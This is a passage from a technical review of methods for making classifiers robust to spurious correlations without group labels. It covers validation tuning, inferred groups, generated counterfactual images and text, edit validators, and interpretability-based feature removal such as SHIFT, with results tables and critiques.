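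| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without group labels for tuning, all three methods did worse than standard training in the same study, which reached 72.6% and 47.2%. The comparison slightly favours standard training, because it had also been tuned on worst-group accuracy, but most of the methods' advantage still disappeared. Tuning on average accuracy usually led to longer training and weaker penalties on the network's parameters, which both make it easier for the network to memorise the rare examples.

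The labelled validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy with a tenth of the validation set (119 images), but only 76.0% with a twentieth. If the groups kept their proportions, the smaller set had about seven images of waterbirds on land. On CelebA, the method reached 82.2% with a twentieth of the validation set, slightly more than with the full set. That twentieth still contained 993 photographs, of which perhaps nine showed blond men.

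Labelling a few hundred examples takes much less work than labelling a whole training set. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that users must be aware of the spurious correlation and define the groups accordingly, which may be difficult in practice. The method therefore doesn't solve the problem of an unknown bias.

### Can a biased model supply the validation groups?

Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, replace the validation labels with a biased model's predictions. They divide the validation set by true label y and by the label b that the biased model predicts. With K labels, this gives K² stand-in groups, S_{y,b}. The score of a candidate model f is its average accuracy over them:

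score(f) = (1/K²) Σ_{y,b} [share of the examples in S_{y,b} that f labels correctly].

For tasks with few labels they found it better to use the lowest of these accuracies.

Suppose a biased model classifies 950 of 1,000 validation images correctly and 50 incorrectly, with each group split evenly between two labels. One candidate model is right on all of the 950 and 20% of the 50. Another is right on 95% of the 950 and 80% of the 50. The first has the higher average accuracy across all images (96.0% against 94.3%), but the second has the higher score when the two groups count equally (87.5% against 60%).

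To get the biased model, Tsirigotis and colleagues usually first train a network on the images without their labels (self-supervised learning). They then freeze this network and fit only a linear classifier to the labels. A classifier this simple can't memorise the unusual examples, so its mistakes remain informative. For Waterbirds, they used a network already trained on ImageNet.

The biased model also helps to train the final one. During training, but not at test time, the score for each label y gets an extra term, η log P(y | b), where P(y | b) is how often that label occurs when the biased model predicts b, and η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose 95% of the images that the biased model calls waterbirds show waterbirds, and the rest show landbirds. With η = 1, the extra terms for these images are −0.05 for "waterbird" and −3.0 for "landbird". To label a landbird on water correctly,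 the network needs enough evidence from the bird to overcome this difference.

The table compares worst-group accuracies. Logit correction trains a biased and a corrected network together, and MaskTune hides parts of the images in a second round of training.

| Method | Group labels for validation? | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Yes | 86.7% | 77.8% |
| Logit correction | Yes | 90.5% | 88.1% |
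| MaskTune | No | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| Tsirigotis and colleagues | No | 86.1% | 86.5% |

The well-tuned baseline in the first row comes from an earlier study, whose standard training did much better than that of Liu and colleagues. On Waterbirds, the new method was no better than this baseline, though it needed no group labels. On CelebA, the new method was almost nine points better than the baseline and within two points of logit correction, but its results varied a lot between runs (a standard deviation of 3.7 points).

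The score is also an imperfect guide to group-balanced test accuracy. Across many settings on Corrupted CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was 0.82. It fell to 0.69 when the biased model was an ordinary network trained from start to finish, which may fit the training set completely.

This method no longer needs any group labels, but it still needs outside information. It works only if a simple classifier relies on the spurious feature. On the reversed Colored MNIST, a simple classifier doesn't, which is also why environment inference failed there.

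### Predictions that flip under a blur

Methods that look for mistakes early in training must stop at the right moment. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) instead examines a network that has finished training and fits nearly all its training examples. The idea is that such a network handles bias-aligned examples with one shared rule but has to memorise the others one by one, so its predictions on those others should be more fragile.

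The test is to blur every training image and see whether the predicted label changes. On Waterbirds, the blur covers about a tenth of the image's width, so it removes fine detail but keeps colours and large shapes.

| Group | Images | Prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

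The blur changed 462 predictions, 169 of them for birds on unexpected backgrounds. Kumar then split each label's images by whether the prediction had changed, and retrained the network, sampling the four resulting sets equally often. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the same procedure used the true groups.

Because of the false alarms, only about a third of the flagged landbirds were on water, so landbirds on water made up roughly 9% of the resampled data instead of 25%. The model's accuracy on them rose from 77.8% to only 81.0%, while resampling with the true groups raised it to 89.7%.

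This is promising but very limited evidence. Kumar used one dataset and one training run per method, and didn't vary the size of the blur or compare the procedure with other ways of inferring groups. The baseline of 57.3% is also well below the 72.6% that Liu and colleagues reported, which leaves more room for improvement. A blur suits Waterbirds because a background remains recognisable without its details. If the spurious feature were a small watermark or a fine texture, blurring might erase it and change the predictions for bias-aligned images instead. Choosing a perturbation may therefore require some idea of what the bias looks like.

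### What if the inferred groups are wrong?

Researchers who use inferred groups to choose a model can pick a bad one even when a good one is available. Delzer and Bender added watermarks to CelebA photographs, made the watermarks more opaque on most of the smiling faces, and trained a network to recognise smiling. Their validation set had only two photographs in each of the two rare groups. They corrected the network with RR-ClArC, which penalises it for responding to the spurious feature, and chose the settings by average accuracy over the four groups.

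The chosen model scored 68.7% on the test set with true group labels and 57.0% with group labels inferred by SpRAy, not far above the uncorrected network's 51.3%. Yet another leading candidate trained with the inferred labels would have done about as well as the best model with true labels. The correction had worked, but mislabelled validation examples led to the choice of a worse model. Of the 30 faces SpRAy assigned to one rare group, only six belonged there.

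On microscope images of ovarian follicles, inferred labels made the choice of RR-ClArC model practically random. Even with correct labels, the choice can be unreliable if a group has very few examples. With two examples, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a search through many settings will probably find a model that gets both right by chance.

Delzer and Bender didn't test Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice or the validation score of Tsirigotis and colleagues. But stand-in groups are also guesses, and their good results come from benchmarks whose validation sets have at least 133 images in every true group. Those results don't show that stand-in groups would work with only two images in a group.

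### Are the hardest examples the biased ones?

CVaR DRO is simpler still: it concentrates on whichever examples currently have the highest loss, without training a biased model first. It did clearly worse than Just Train Twice. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of CVaR DRO's high-loss examples fluctuated between 1% and 10%, compared with a steady 19% of Just Train Twice's error set.

Liu and colleagues found a similar effect when they updated the error set during training. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when they updated it every 10 epochs and 88.6% when they updated it every 50. A network that is already correcting its bias makes different mistakes from a biased one, so its mistakes are a poorer guide to the bias.

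In language models, the link between high loss and bias can be weaker still. In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) trained four older language models to fill in missing words in sentences about gender, race and religion. One of their training objectives, TopK, averages only the largest losses in each batch. Another, TopK-AE, first sorts sentences into groups without using labels for the kind of bias each one concerns. Their own method, RobustDebias, adds those labels.

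The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model preferred a stereotypical completion to an anti-stereotypical one. The ideal is 50.

| Objective | Uses the type of bias? | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 59.2 | 65.1 | 59.2 | 62.4 |
| TopK | No | 65.9 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.9 |
| TopK-AE | No | 53.3 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 56.6 |
| RobustDebias | Yes | 52.3 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 55.9 |

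TopK increased stereotyping in BERT and reduced it in the other three models. A missing word can be hard to predict for reasons unrelated to stereotypes, such as its rarity.

TopK-AE did almost as well as RobustDebias here, but it was less reliable elsewhere. After training on data covering six kinds of bias, RoBERTa had a racial bias of 0.47 on a test of word associations, where 0 is ideal. TopK-AE raised this to 0.63, while RobustDebias lowered it to 0.20. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that robust optimisation doesn't remove bias without bias-specific information. They trained each model only once per method, so the small differences in the table may be due to chance, though the large reversals are less likely to be.

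### Biases outside the benchmarks

In Waterbirds, every image has a background that strongly suggests a label. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that real biases are usually weaker and affect fewer examples. They measure the magnitude of a bias by how much a feature value a changes the distribution of labels,

ρ(a) = Σ_y P(y) log [P(y) / P(y | a)],

and its prevalence by the share of examples that have a feature value with ρ above some threshold.

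In the Waterbirds training data, ρ is 0.96 for water and 0.43 for land. With a threshold of 0.1, both backgrounds count as biased and the prevalence is 1. In CelebA, ρ is 0.18 for men but 0.03 for women, so only men count and the prevalence is 0.42. Kuang and colleagues report a prevalence of 0.15 for race in COMPAS and 0.08 for a link between men and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. A skateboard makes it more likely that the person is a man, but most pictures don't show one, and its absence is a weak clue to the person's gender.

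They also prove that, with two labels and a feature with two values, both values can be strongly predictive only if the feature is about as common as the label it predicts. Benchmark designers can arrange this, but there is no reason to expect it in data that nobody designed.

Learning from a biased model's mistakes works poorly when the bias is rare in the training data. Most examples are then neutral, with no strong shortcut toward or away from the correct label, and the supposedly biased model learns the core feature from them. Its loss on these examples is low, so Learning from Failure gives them little weight, even though they are the best examples for learning the task.

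Kuang and colleagues tested this on versions of Colored MNIST with different kinds of bias. The table shows average accuracy on a balanced test set. The last column gives results for their own remedy, which cuts the biased model's training images into patches and shuffles the patches. This destroys the digit's shape but keeps its colour.

| Bias in the training data | Standard training | Learning from Failure | With shuffled patches |
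|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, in all examples | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Strong, in few examples | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| Weak, in few examples | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

Learning from Failure helped only in the first case, which resembles the usual benchmarks. When the bias was strong but affected few examples, it lowered accuracy on the bias-conflicting images from 85.2% to 58.0%. Shuffling recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, but the result was still slightly below standard training in the last three cases. Shuffling recovered less on unbiased CIFAR-10 images, where standard training scored 67.9%, Learning from Failure 52.0% and Learning from Failure with shuffling 57.3%.

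These datasets imitate the sparseness of real biases but are artificial. On real data, Kuang and colleagues found that Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 73.1% on CelebA and from 50.9% to 59.5% on CivilComments. It lowered worst-group accuracy from 76.4% to 73.0% on MultiNLI, where the shortcut is weak. The methods can therefore work on real data if the bias is strong enough.

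Users can shuffle the patches without knowing the bias, but they must know that the core feature is a shape and that the spurious feature will survive the shuffling. They must also decide whether to apply a debiasing method. On Colored MNIST, the wrong decision could lose 24 points or miss a gain of 11, and a validation set with the same bias as the training data would be a poor guide to the right one.

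## Can the missing examples be generated instead of collected?

Methods that learn from a biased model's mistakes, such as Learning from Failure, need some training examples on which that model is wrong. If every example fits the bias, there are none. An image or language model might generate them instead, but a generated example helps only if it changes the spurious feature and keeps the core one. The inputs and labels alone aren't enough to tell which feature is which, so that information has to come from somewhere else.

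### When every training example fits the bias

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Jung, Shim and colleagues, 2023) tested this case by removing every bias-conflicting image from several datasets. Each digit in Colored MNIST then always has its own colour, and each kind of object in Corrupted CIFAR-10 always has its own type of corruption, such as fog or pixelation. The table shows accuracy on unbiased test images, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

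| Dataset | Bias-conflicting training images | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Jung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0% | 12.5% | 13.2% | 96.2% |
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 39.1% | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 83.9% | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0% | 16.1% | 15.9% | 28.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 20.9% | 25.6% | 31.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 41.1% | 48.5% | 42.8% |

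Their method has three steps:

1. Train StarGAN, an image translator, on the biased data. One part of it learns to recognise the labels, and another learns to alter an image until the first part assigns it a different label.
2. Make an altered copy of each training image, choosing the new label at random.
3. Train the final classifier on both versions, with the original label for both, and make its internal representations of the two versions agree.

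Suppose all the threes are red and all the sevens are blue. The easiest way to make a red three pass for a seven is to colour it blue. The result is a blue three, which is the kind of example that was missing.

The third step uses a contrastive loss. For an image i and its altered copy j, the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(i, j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(i, k)/τ) ],

where sim measures how similar two representations are, τ is a setting, and the sum runs over all the other images in the batch. The loss is low when the red three is closer to the blue three than to anything else. Colour can't make them similar, so the representation has to use shape.

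All this assumes that the translator learns the bias before the core feature. Jung and colleagues checked this with two classifiers, one for colour and one for digits, both trained on unbiased data. During StarGAN's training, the altered images soon took on the colour associated with the new label but not the shape of the new digit.

The 96.2% also depends on colour being the spurious feature. If someone wanted a classifier that names the colour, the training set would be the same, and the method would teach it to ignore colour.

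The gain on Corrupted CIFAR-10 was much smaller. Accuracy was 24.3% without the contrastive loss and 18.3% without the translator, so both parts helped. Jung and colleagues note that the translator may not change the bias completely. It also can't easily restore details that pixelation has destroyed, so some corruptions are probably harder to swap than colours.

The result for faces was weak too. The task was to tell young people from old ones after training on young women and old men. Accuracy on young men and old women rose from 37.9% to 48.8%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

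*Diffusing DeBias* (2025) takes the opposite approach and generates more images that fit the bias. It points out that the biased helper model in methods like Learning from Failure can quickly memorise the rare bias-conflicting images and stop getting them wrong. Training the helper only on generated, strongly biased images prevents this. But the main model still needs real bias-conflicting images for the helper to find, so the method doesn't help when there are none.

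### Generating a balanced set

If the groups are known, the obvious approach is to generate the missing examples. *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* (2025) generates equal numbers of images for every group and trains a classifier on them. *To do($x$) or not to do($x$)* (2026) adds one synthetic medical image for each real one, with the proportions reversed. If 90% of the real images of women show healthy patients, only 10% of the synthetic ones do, so half of the combined images of women show healthy patients. The extra images improved the classifier at every level of bias tested. Both methods rely on the user to identify the bias.

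Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, try to do this without knowing the groups:

1. Sort the training images with each label into clusters, using features from CLIP, a general model of images and text.
2. Invent a word for each cluster and fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw what the word stands for. A prompt then consists of "a photo of", the label and the invented word.
3. Merge clusters whose words have become nearly synonymous. Generate as many new images as there are real ones, mostly from rare clusters, and train a classifier on both.
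4. Generate a small set with equal numbers from every merged cluster, and use it to refit the classifier's last layer.

The last step is deep feature reweighting (DFR), with generated images replacing the balanced held-out set. To test this step separately, Luo and colleagues trained classifiers on the original images only and refitted the last layer with either a hand-made or a generated set. MetaShift, their third dataset, contains images of cats and dogs next to different objects. The table gives worst-group accuracies.

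| Set used to refit the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 73.2% | 44.6% | 64.2% |
| Hand-made | 89.7% | 62.8% | 69.5% |
| Generated, small | 84.1% | 80.2% | 62.6% |
| Generated, medium | 88.6% | 82.6% | 68.5% |
| Generated, large | 85.9% | 79.5% | 73.4% |

On Waterbirds, the best generated set did almost as well as the hand-made one. Its apparent 20-point lead on CelebA is misleading because Luo and colleagues, as they acknowledge, left out DFR's repeated subsampling and its penalty on large weights. With these measures, Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.3% on CelebA, and Alavi, averaging over 20 subsets, reached 89.9%. The generated set is therefore about six or seven points behind a hand-made set used with these measures, although it might also improve with them.

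The results also vary with the size of the generated set, shifting by more than four points on Waterbirds and almost eleven on MetaShift. Without group labels, a user wouldn't know which size to choose.

The full method, with synthetic images in both stages, reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.5% on Waterbirds, 85.7% on CelebA and 79.1% on MetaShift. Most of the gain on the first two came from refitting the last layer. Adding synthetic images to the training set without refitting raised worst-group accuracy to only 77.5% on Waterbirds and 49.8% on CelebA. Adding images from an unmodified Stable Diffusion, prompted with only the label, slightly lowered worst-group accuracy.

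*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) lists likely reasons why generated images make poor training data: the images distort textures and structures, get fine detail wrong, and vary less than real ones. These flaws can also become a new shortcut. If most of the waterbirds on land are synthetic, a classifier can learn to label synthetic-looking birds as waterbirds. To prevent this, an earlier method that Luo and colleagues describe trains first on balanced synthetic images and then separately on real ones.

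SAGE gets its information about the bias mainly from CLIP, which tends to put pictures with similar backgrounds or people of the same gender in the same cluster. Luo and colleagues measured this afterwards with the true group labels. On average, 93.7% of the Waterbirds images in a cluster shared the cluster's most common background, and 98.2% of the CelebA images in a cluster shared its most common gender.

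Most birds in Waterbirds are on their expected background, so treating all birds with the same label as one cluster would already give 86.0%. This makes the Waterbirds figure less impressive. The same calculation for CelebA gives only 58.0%, so the CelebA figure does show that the clusters separate men from women.

However, CLIP's features don't identify background or gender as the spurious feature. SAGE balances every difference that CLIP picks up, including pose and lighting, and depends on the bias being among them. It also forms clusters separately for each label, so if the training data had no waterbirds on land, there would be no cluster of them to draw from. Two of the rare combinations on Waterbirds came from clusters of 25 images each, so this method mainly multiplies examples that someone has already collected.

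### How many shortcuts must the edits cover?

Editing a real photograph changes less than generating a new one. For example, a program could paste a cut-out bird onto a new background, and a second model, the validator, could check that the bird is unchanged. But the edits may miss a shortcut when there are several, and the validator may accept an edit that changed the bird. Alavi analyses both problems in a simplified linear model.

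In this model, each feature points to the right label in a share u of the training examples, independently of the others given the label. Logistic regression then gives the feature a strength of

s = log [u / (1 − u)].

A feature that is right 80% of the time has a strength of 1.39, and one that is right 90% of the time has a strength of 2.20. Edits cover a shortcut if they set it at random, which reduces its strength to zero. The model classifies a group correctly if this sum is positive:

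s_core + (strengths of uncovered shortcuts that point the right way) − (strengths of uncovered shortcuts that point the wrong way).

The table shows the sum for a core feature that is right 80% of the time and two shortcuts, a background and an object, that are each right 90% of the time.

| Edits cover | Only the background misleads | Only the object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 1.39 | −3.01 |
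| The object | −0.81 | 3.58 | −0.81 |
| Both | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Covering only the object makes the model fail when only the background is misleading. This is the Whac-a-Mole effect known from UrbanCars. The lowest number in each row still rises, and Alavi proves that covering another shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy in this model.

Generated examples don't always have to cover every shortcut. A core feature that is right 95% of the time has a strength of 2.94, which outweighs either of the two shortcuts alone but not both together, so covering one of them would be enough.

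Alavi found the same pattern in a neural network trained on a version of Waterbirds that adds a watermark as a second shortcut. Covering the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4% but lowered accuracy on images where only the watermark was misleading from 97.3% to 93.5%. Covering both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

### How many bad edits can training tolerate?

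A bad edit might turn a waterbird into a landbird and keep the label "waterbird". If the validator accepts it, the core feature becomes less reliable. Suppose the core feature is right in a share p of the original examples, and a share δ of the accepted edits are bad. After editing, it is right in a share

p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ

of the examples. For p = 0.95, this equals 0.95 − 0.9δ. How far it can fall depends on what it has to outweigh:

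- If the edits cover every shortcut, the core feature only has to be right more than half the time. This requires 0.95 − 0.9δ > 0.5, so δ must be below 0.45/0.9 = 50%.
- If one shortcut that is right 90% of the time remains uncovered, the core feature has to be more reliable than that. This requires 0.95 − 0.9δ > 0.9, so δ must be below 0.05/0.9 = 5.6%.

The general formula is

δ* = [p − σ(R)] / (2p − 1),

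where R is the total strength of the uncovered shortcuts and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)) converts this total back into a share. With two uncovered 90% shortcuts, σ(R) is 98.8%. That is more than 95%, so even a perfect validator wouldn't be good enough.

A tolerance of 5.6% is hard to verify. If a person checks 50 accepted edits and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level. Verifying the tolerance would take at least 53 checks without an error. This is much less work than collecting a balanced dataset, but it still requires a small amount of clean data, because someone has to judge correctly whether each edit kept the core feature.

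The formula also assumes that the labels are equally common. On the watermarked Waterbirds, Alavi first predicted that the networks would tolerate 10% bad edits with only the background covered and 50% with both shortcuts covered, but they failed at lower rates. One of the two labels makes up only 21% of the data, and accounting for this reduces the predictions to 3% and 21%, which fit the results much better. With only the background covered, a 5% rate of bad edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, slightly below the accuracy with no editing.

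The risk is greatest when an uncovered shortcut is never wrong in the training data. A bad edit then creates an example in which the core feature is wrong and the shortcut is still right, so only the shortcut fits every example. Alavi proves that, under certain conditions, a single bad edit can make a linear model ignore the core feature entirely if the model fits its training data perfectly. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one bad edit reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. A penalty on large weights prevented this. In a neural network with four shortcuts, worst-group accuracy declined more gradually. When the edits covered all four shortcuts, it fell from 73.3% to 54.7% with 30% of the edits bad.

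### Exact edits and generated edits

Alavi also built a method, MD-PEEL, that looks for the shortcuts itself:

1. Collect held-out images that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, and training images it classifies with the most confidence.
2. Use a model that describes images to caption both sets, and a language model to turn the differences into hypotheses, such as "a sea background".
3. Edit images to add or remove each suspected feature, and let a validator reject edits that change the main object.
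4. Keep the kinds of edit that change the classifier's score more than harmless edits do, check a sample for errors, and retrain on edited images.

The edits were either exact or generated. Exact edits used the same operations that the benchmarks' makers had used to combine the images, such as placing the same bird on a new background. Image-editing models made the generated edits. The table compares worst-group accuracies. DFR uses group labels. Spawrious contains pictures of dog breeds in different locations. One version links each breed to one location and the other links it to several.

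| Benchmark | Standard training | Exact edits | Generated edits | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | – | 42.8% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one location | 55.1% | – | 73.2% | 71.9% |
| Spawrious, several locations | 34.1% | – | 46.5% | 44.1% |

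MD-PEEL used no group labels, yet with exact edits it did better than DFR. But the language model only had to match its hypotheses to a list of operations (a background swap, a watermark switch and an object swap) that already included the right edit. Alavi acknowledges that this tests selection, not the discovery of new edits.

Some of the validation data was clean as well. The UrbanCars set is balanced across groups, and the backgrounds in the Waterbirds set don't predict the type of bird, so the classifier's mistakes are unusually informative. On the watermarked version, only 10–13% of the difficult images showed a bird on an unexpected background, but the method still identified the background every time, so it doesn't depend entirely on a balanced validation set.

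Generated edits improved on standard training on every dataset except CelebA, but they were 13 to 22 points worse than exact edits. This was mainly because many generated edits didn't make the intended change. On the three bird and car datasets, only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the true background, though some weren't meant to. None of the three editing models could reliably add or remove a watermark.

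On CelebA, the method correctly flagged gender as a possible bias, but the editing models could rarely change a person's gender without changing anything else. In one run, checks removed the direct gender edit and left only edits for beards and sports stadiums. In the other two, no edit passed the checks. A blond man's gender and hair colour are both visible around his face, so there is no simple way to replace one and keep the other.

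### Where does the validator get its knowledge?

The validator needs information about which feature is the core one. In a pilot, Alavi used an image editor with no protection for the main object, and it redrew the bird or car in at least three-quarters of the edits. The validator was a general model of images and text, and between 39% and 81% of the edits it accepted had altered the object, far more than most of the tolerances calculated above.

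The solution was to have a separate model outline the bird or car, so that the editor could change only the area around it. This reduced the share of accepted edits that damaged the object to almost zero. Users of the method no longer had to specify the bias, but they did have to specify which object to protect, which is easy for a bird in a landscape.

CLIP was an even worse validator when another network searched for edits that would change the classifier's prediction. On two datasets, CLIP accepted 79% and 92% of the edits that had altered the core feature. Some of these edits replaced most of the picture with coloured stripes. CLIP is also biased. When Alavi used it to classify the Waterbirds images directly, its worst-group accuracy was only 71.0%. A validator that partly relies on the background may reject a good edit because the background has changed, or accept a bad edit because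 the background is the same.

### Rewriting the training data of language models

Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, apply the idea to instruction tuning, in which a language model learns from example questions and answers. They rewrite some of the examples until a biased feature B no longer helps to predict the answer Y. In terms of information theory, the information gain has to be zero:

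H(Y) − H(Y | B) = 0,

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer and H(Y | B) is the uncertainty that remains once B is known. This holds when every answer is as common with the feature as without it. They also want all answers to be equally common.

Suppose a dataset has 500 positive and 500 negative film reviews, and a negation word such as "not" appears in 20 of the positive reviews and 80 of the negative ones. A model could rewrite 60 of the other positive reviews to include a negation word without changing their meaning. For example, it might replace "remembering" with "cannot forget". Both classes would then have 80 reviews with a negation word and 420 without. The method calculates the smallest number of rewrites that will balance the data.

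The procedure first fine-tunes a language model on the original data. An earlier method by some of the same researchers then uses this biased model to describe the features it relies on. The original model rewrites the examples, and a fresh copy trains on the result. Knowledge of the bias therefore comes from language models, including one that has learned it.

The table shows accuracy for two models from 2024, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 2-9B, both trained on data that Llama had rewritten. Like HANS, PAWS is a challenge set of sentence pairs that share many words, but it tests for shortcuts that a model might learn from a set of duplicate questions rather than from MultiNLI.

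| Test set | Llama, original data | Llama, rewritten data | Gemma, original data | Gemma, rewritten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84.3% | 83.8% | 76.2% | 75.7% |
| HANS | 69.4% | 72.3% | 65.5% | 67.0% |
| Duplicate questions | 86.3% | 85.7% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| PAWS | 62.2% | 65.3% | 57.1% | 60.5% |

The gains on the challenge sets are 1.5 to 3.4 points, and the losses on ordinary data are about half a point. Sun and colleagues had no suitable challenge sets for sentiment and question answering, and accuracy on the ordinary test sets hardly changed, so it is unclear how much bias the rewriting removed for these tasks.

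The gains may be modest partly because the method rewrote only one feature per task, the first on an automatically produced list. For MultiNLI, this was the number of words the two sentences share. The next feature was similarity in meaning, which is partly what the task is about. Balancing it might have removed useful evidence along with the bias, so someone still has to decide which features on the list are spurious.

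A validator should check that the biased feature has changed and that the original answer is still correct. The checks on the rewritten examples can show only the first. A program measures word overlap or looks for negation words, and the biased model estimates how famous a person or place is. The share of edits that made the original answer wrong is therefore unknown.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) makes the opposite kind of edit. It finds word pairs that are strongly associated with one label, then has a language model change the rest of the example so that a different label is correct. The word pair then appears with two labels and no longer predicts either. This method does check the labels, and discards any new example on which the checks disagree. But word counts don't show whether a word pair is a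 shortcut or is relevant to the answer.

A language model's general knowledge can help with that distinction. *UNMASK* (2026) gives a language model batches of unlabelled training texts and prompts it to find recurring patterns that aren't logically necessary for the task. For each pattern, the model also writes a small automated test that can be run on any text, which makes it easy to count how often the pattern occurs with each label. A separate language model then produces edits.

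A good list of edits may make it unnecessary to find the shortcut. Alavi trained a model on MultiNLI with twelve kinds of rewriting and tested it on HANS. The model scored 64.7% when all twelve were used equally, 62.8% when MD-PEEL chose among them and 59.0% without rewriting. When all twelve were used equally, the knowledge of the bias came from whoever compiled the list.

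## Can a person identify the bias inside the model instead?

A person can decide that a classifier that predicts people's professions shouldn't use gender, even if gender and profession coincide in every training example. No statistic computed from such data can replace that decision, because inputs and labels alone don't show which feature is spurious. But the person first has to find out what the classifier uses, and the numbers inside a neural network usually have no obvious meaning. Interpretability research tries to translate those numbers into concepts that people recognise.

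### Switching off features by hand

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier on professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so there were no bias-conflicting examples. The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model.

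A language model turns text into lists of numbers called activations. A single number often responds to several unrelated things, so Marks and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite the activations x as

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, here called an internal feature, and fᵢ(x) measures how active it is. The term b is the same for every text, and ε(x) is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both this error and the total activity of the features, so only a few are active at once. Each feature is then more likely to have a single recognisable meaning.

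SHIFT has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's loss m would rise without each feature, using −fᵢ × ∂m/∂fᵢ or a more accurate version of this formula. Keep the features with large effects.
2. Have a person read the passages of general text that activate each feature most strongly, look at the words it makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features, which means setting their activity to zero.
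4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biased data with those features still off.

The first step left 67 features. The researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, gender accuracy (ideally 50%) is the share of predictions that match the person's gender if "professor" counts as "man" and "nurse" as "woman".

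| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

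SHIFT with retraining came within three percentage points of the worst-group accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data. Choosing features by human judgement also gave better worst-group accuracy than using balanced data to choose the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. The autoencoders were essential, because the researchers could interpret almost none of the individual neurons and gave up sorting them by hand.

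The correction needed no labelled examples beyond the biased ones. The information these lacked came from the researchers' understanding of the task and from the general text that gave the features their meaning. But the researchers had built the dataset and knew that gender was the problem, so the experiment doesn't show whether someone without this knowledge would have picked the same features.

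### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the bias. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to prevent a language model from learning it. As *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains, the method takes directions that stand for known concepts and removes them from the model's activations while the model trains on a new task. For a direction v of length 1, removing it from an activation h gives

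h′ = h − (h · v) v.

The model then has to learn the task without that direction, so it also loses anything useful that the concept contributes. The 2026 paper therefore proposes leaving the concept in place and changing the training updates so that the model doesn't learn to connect it with the task. Its method finds the direction automatically from the changes that fine-tuning makes to the model's weights, so no one has to label a concept. But the method must assume something about how a spurious direction differs from a useful one.

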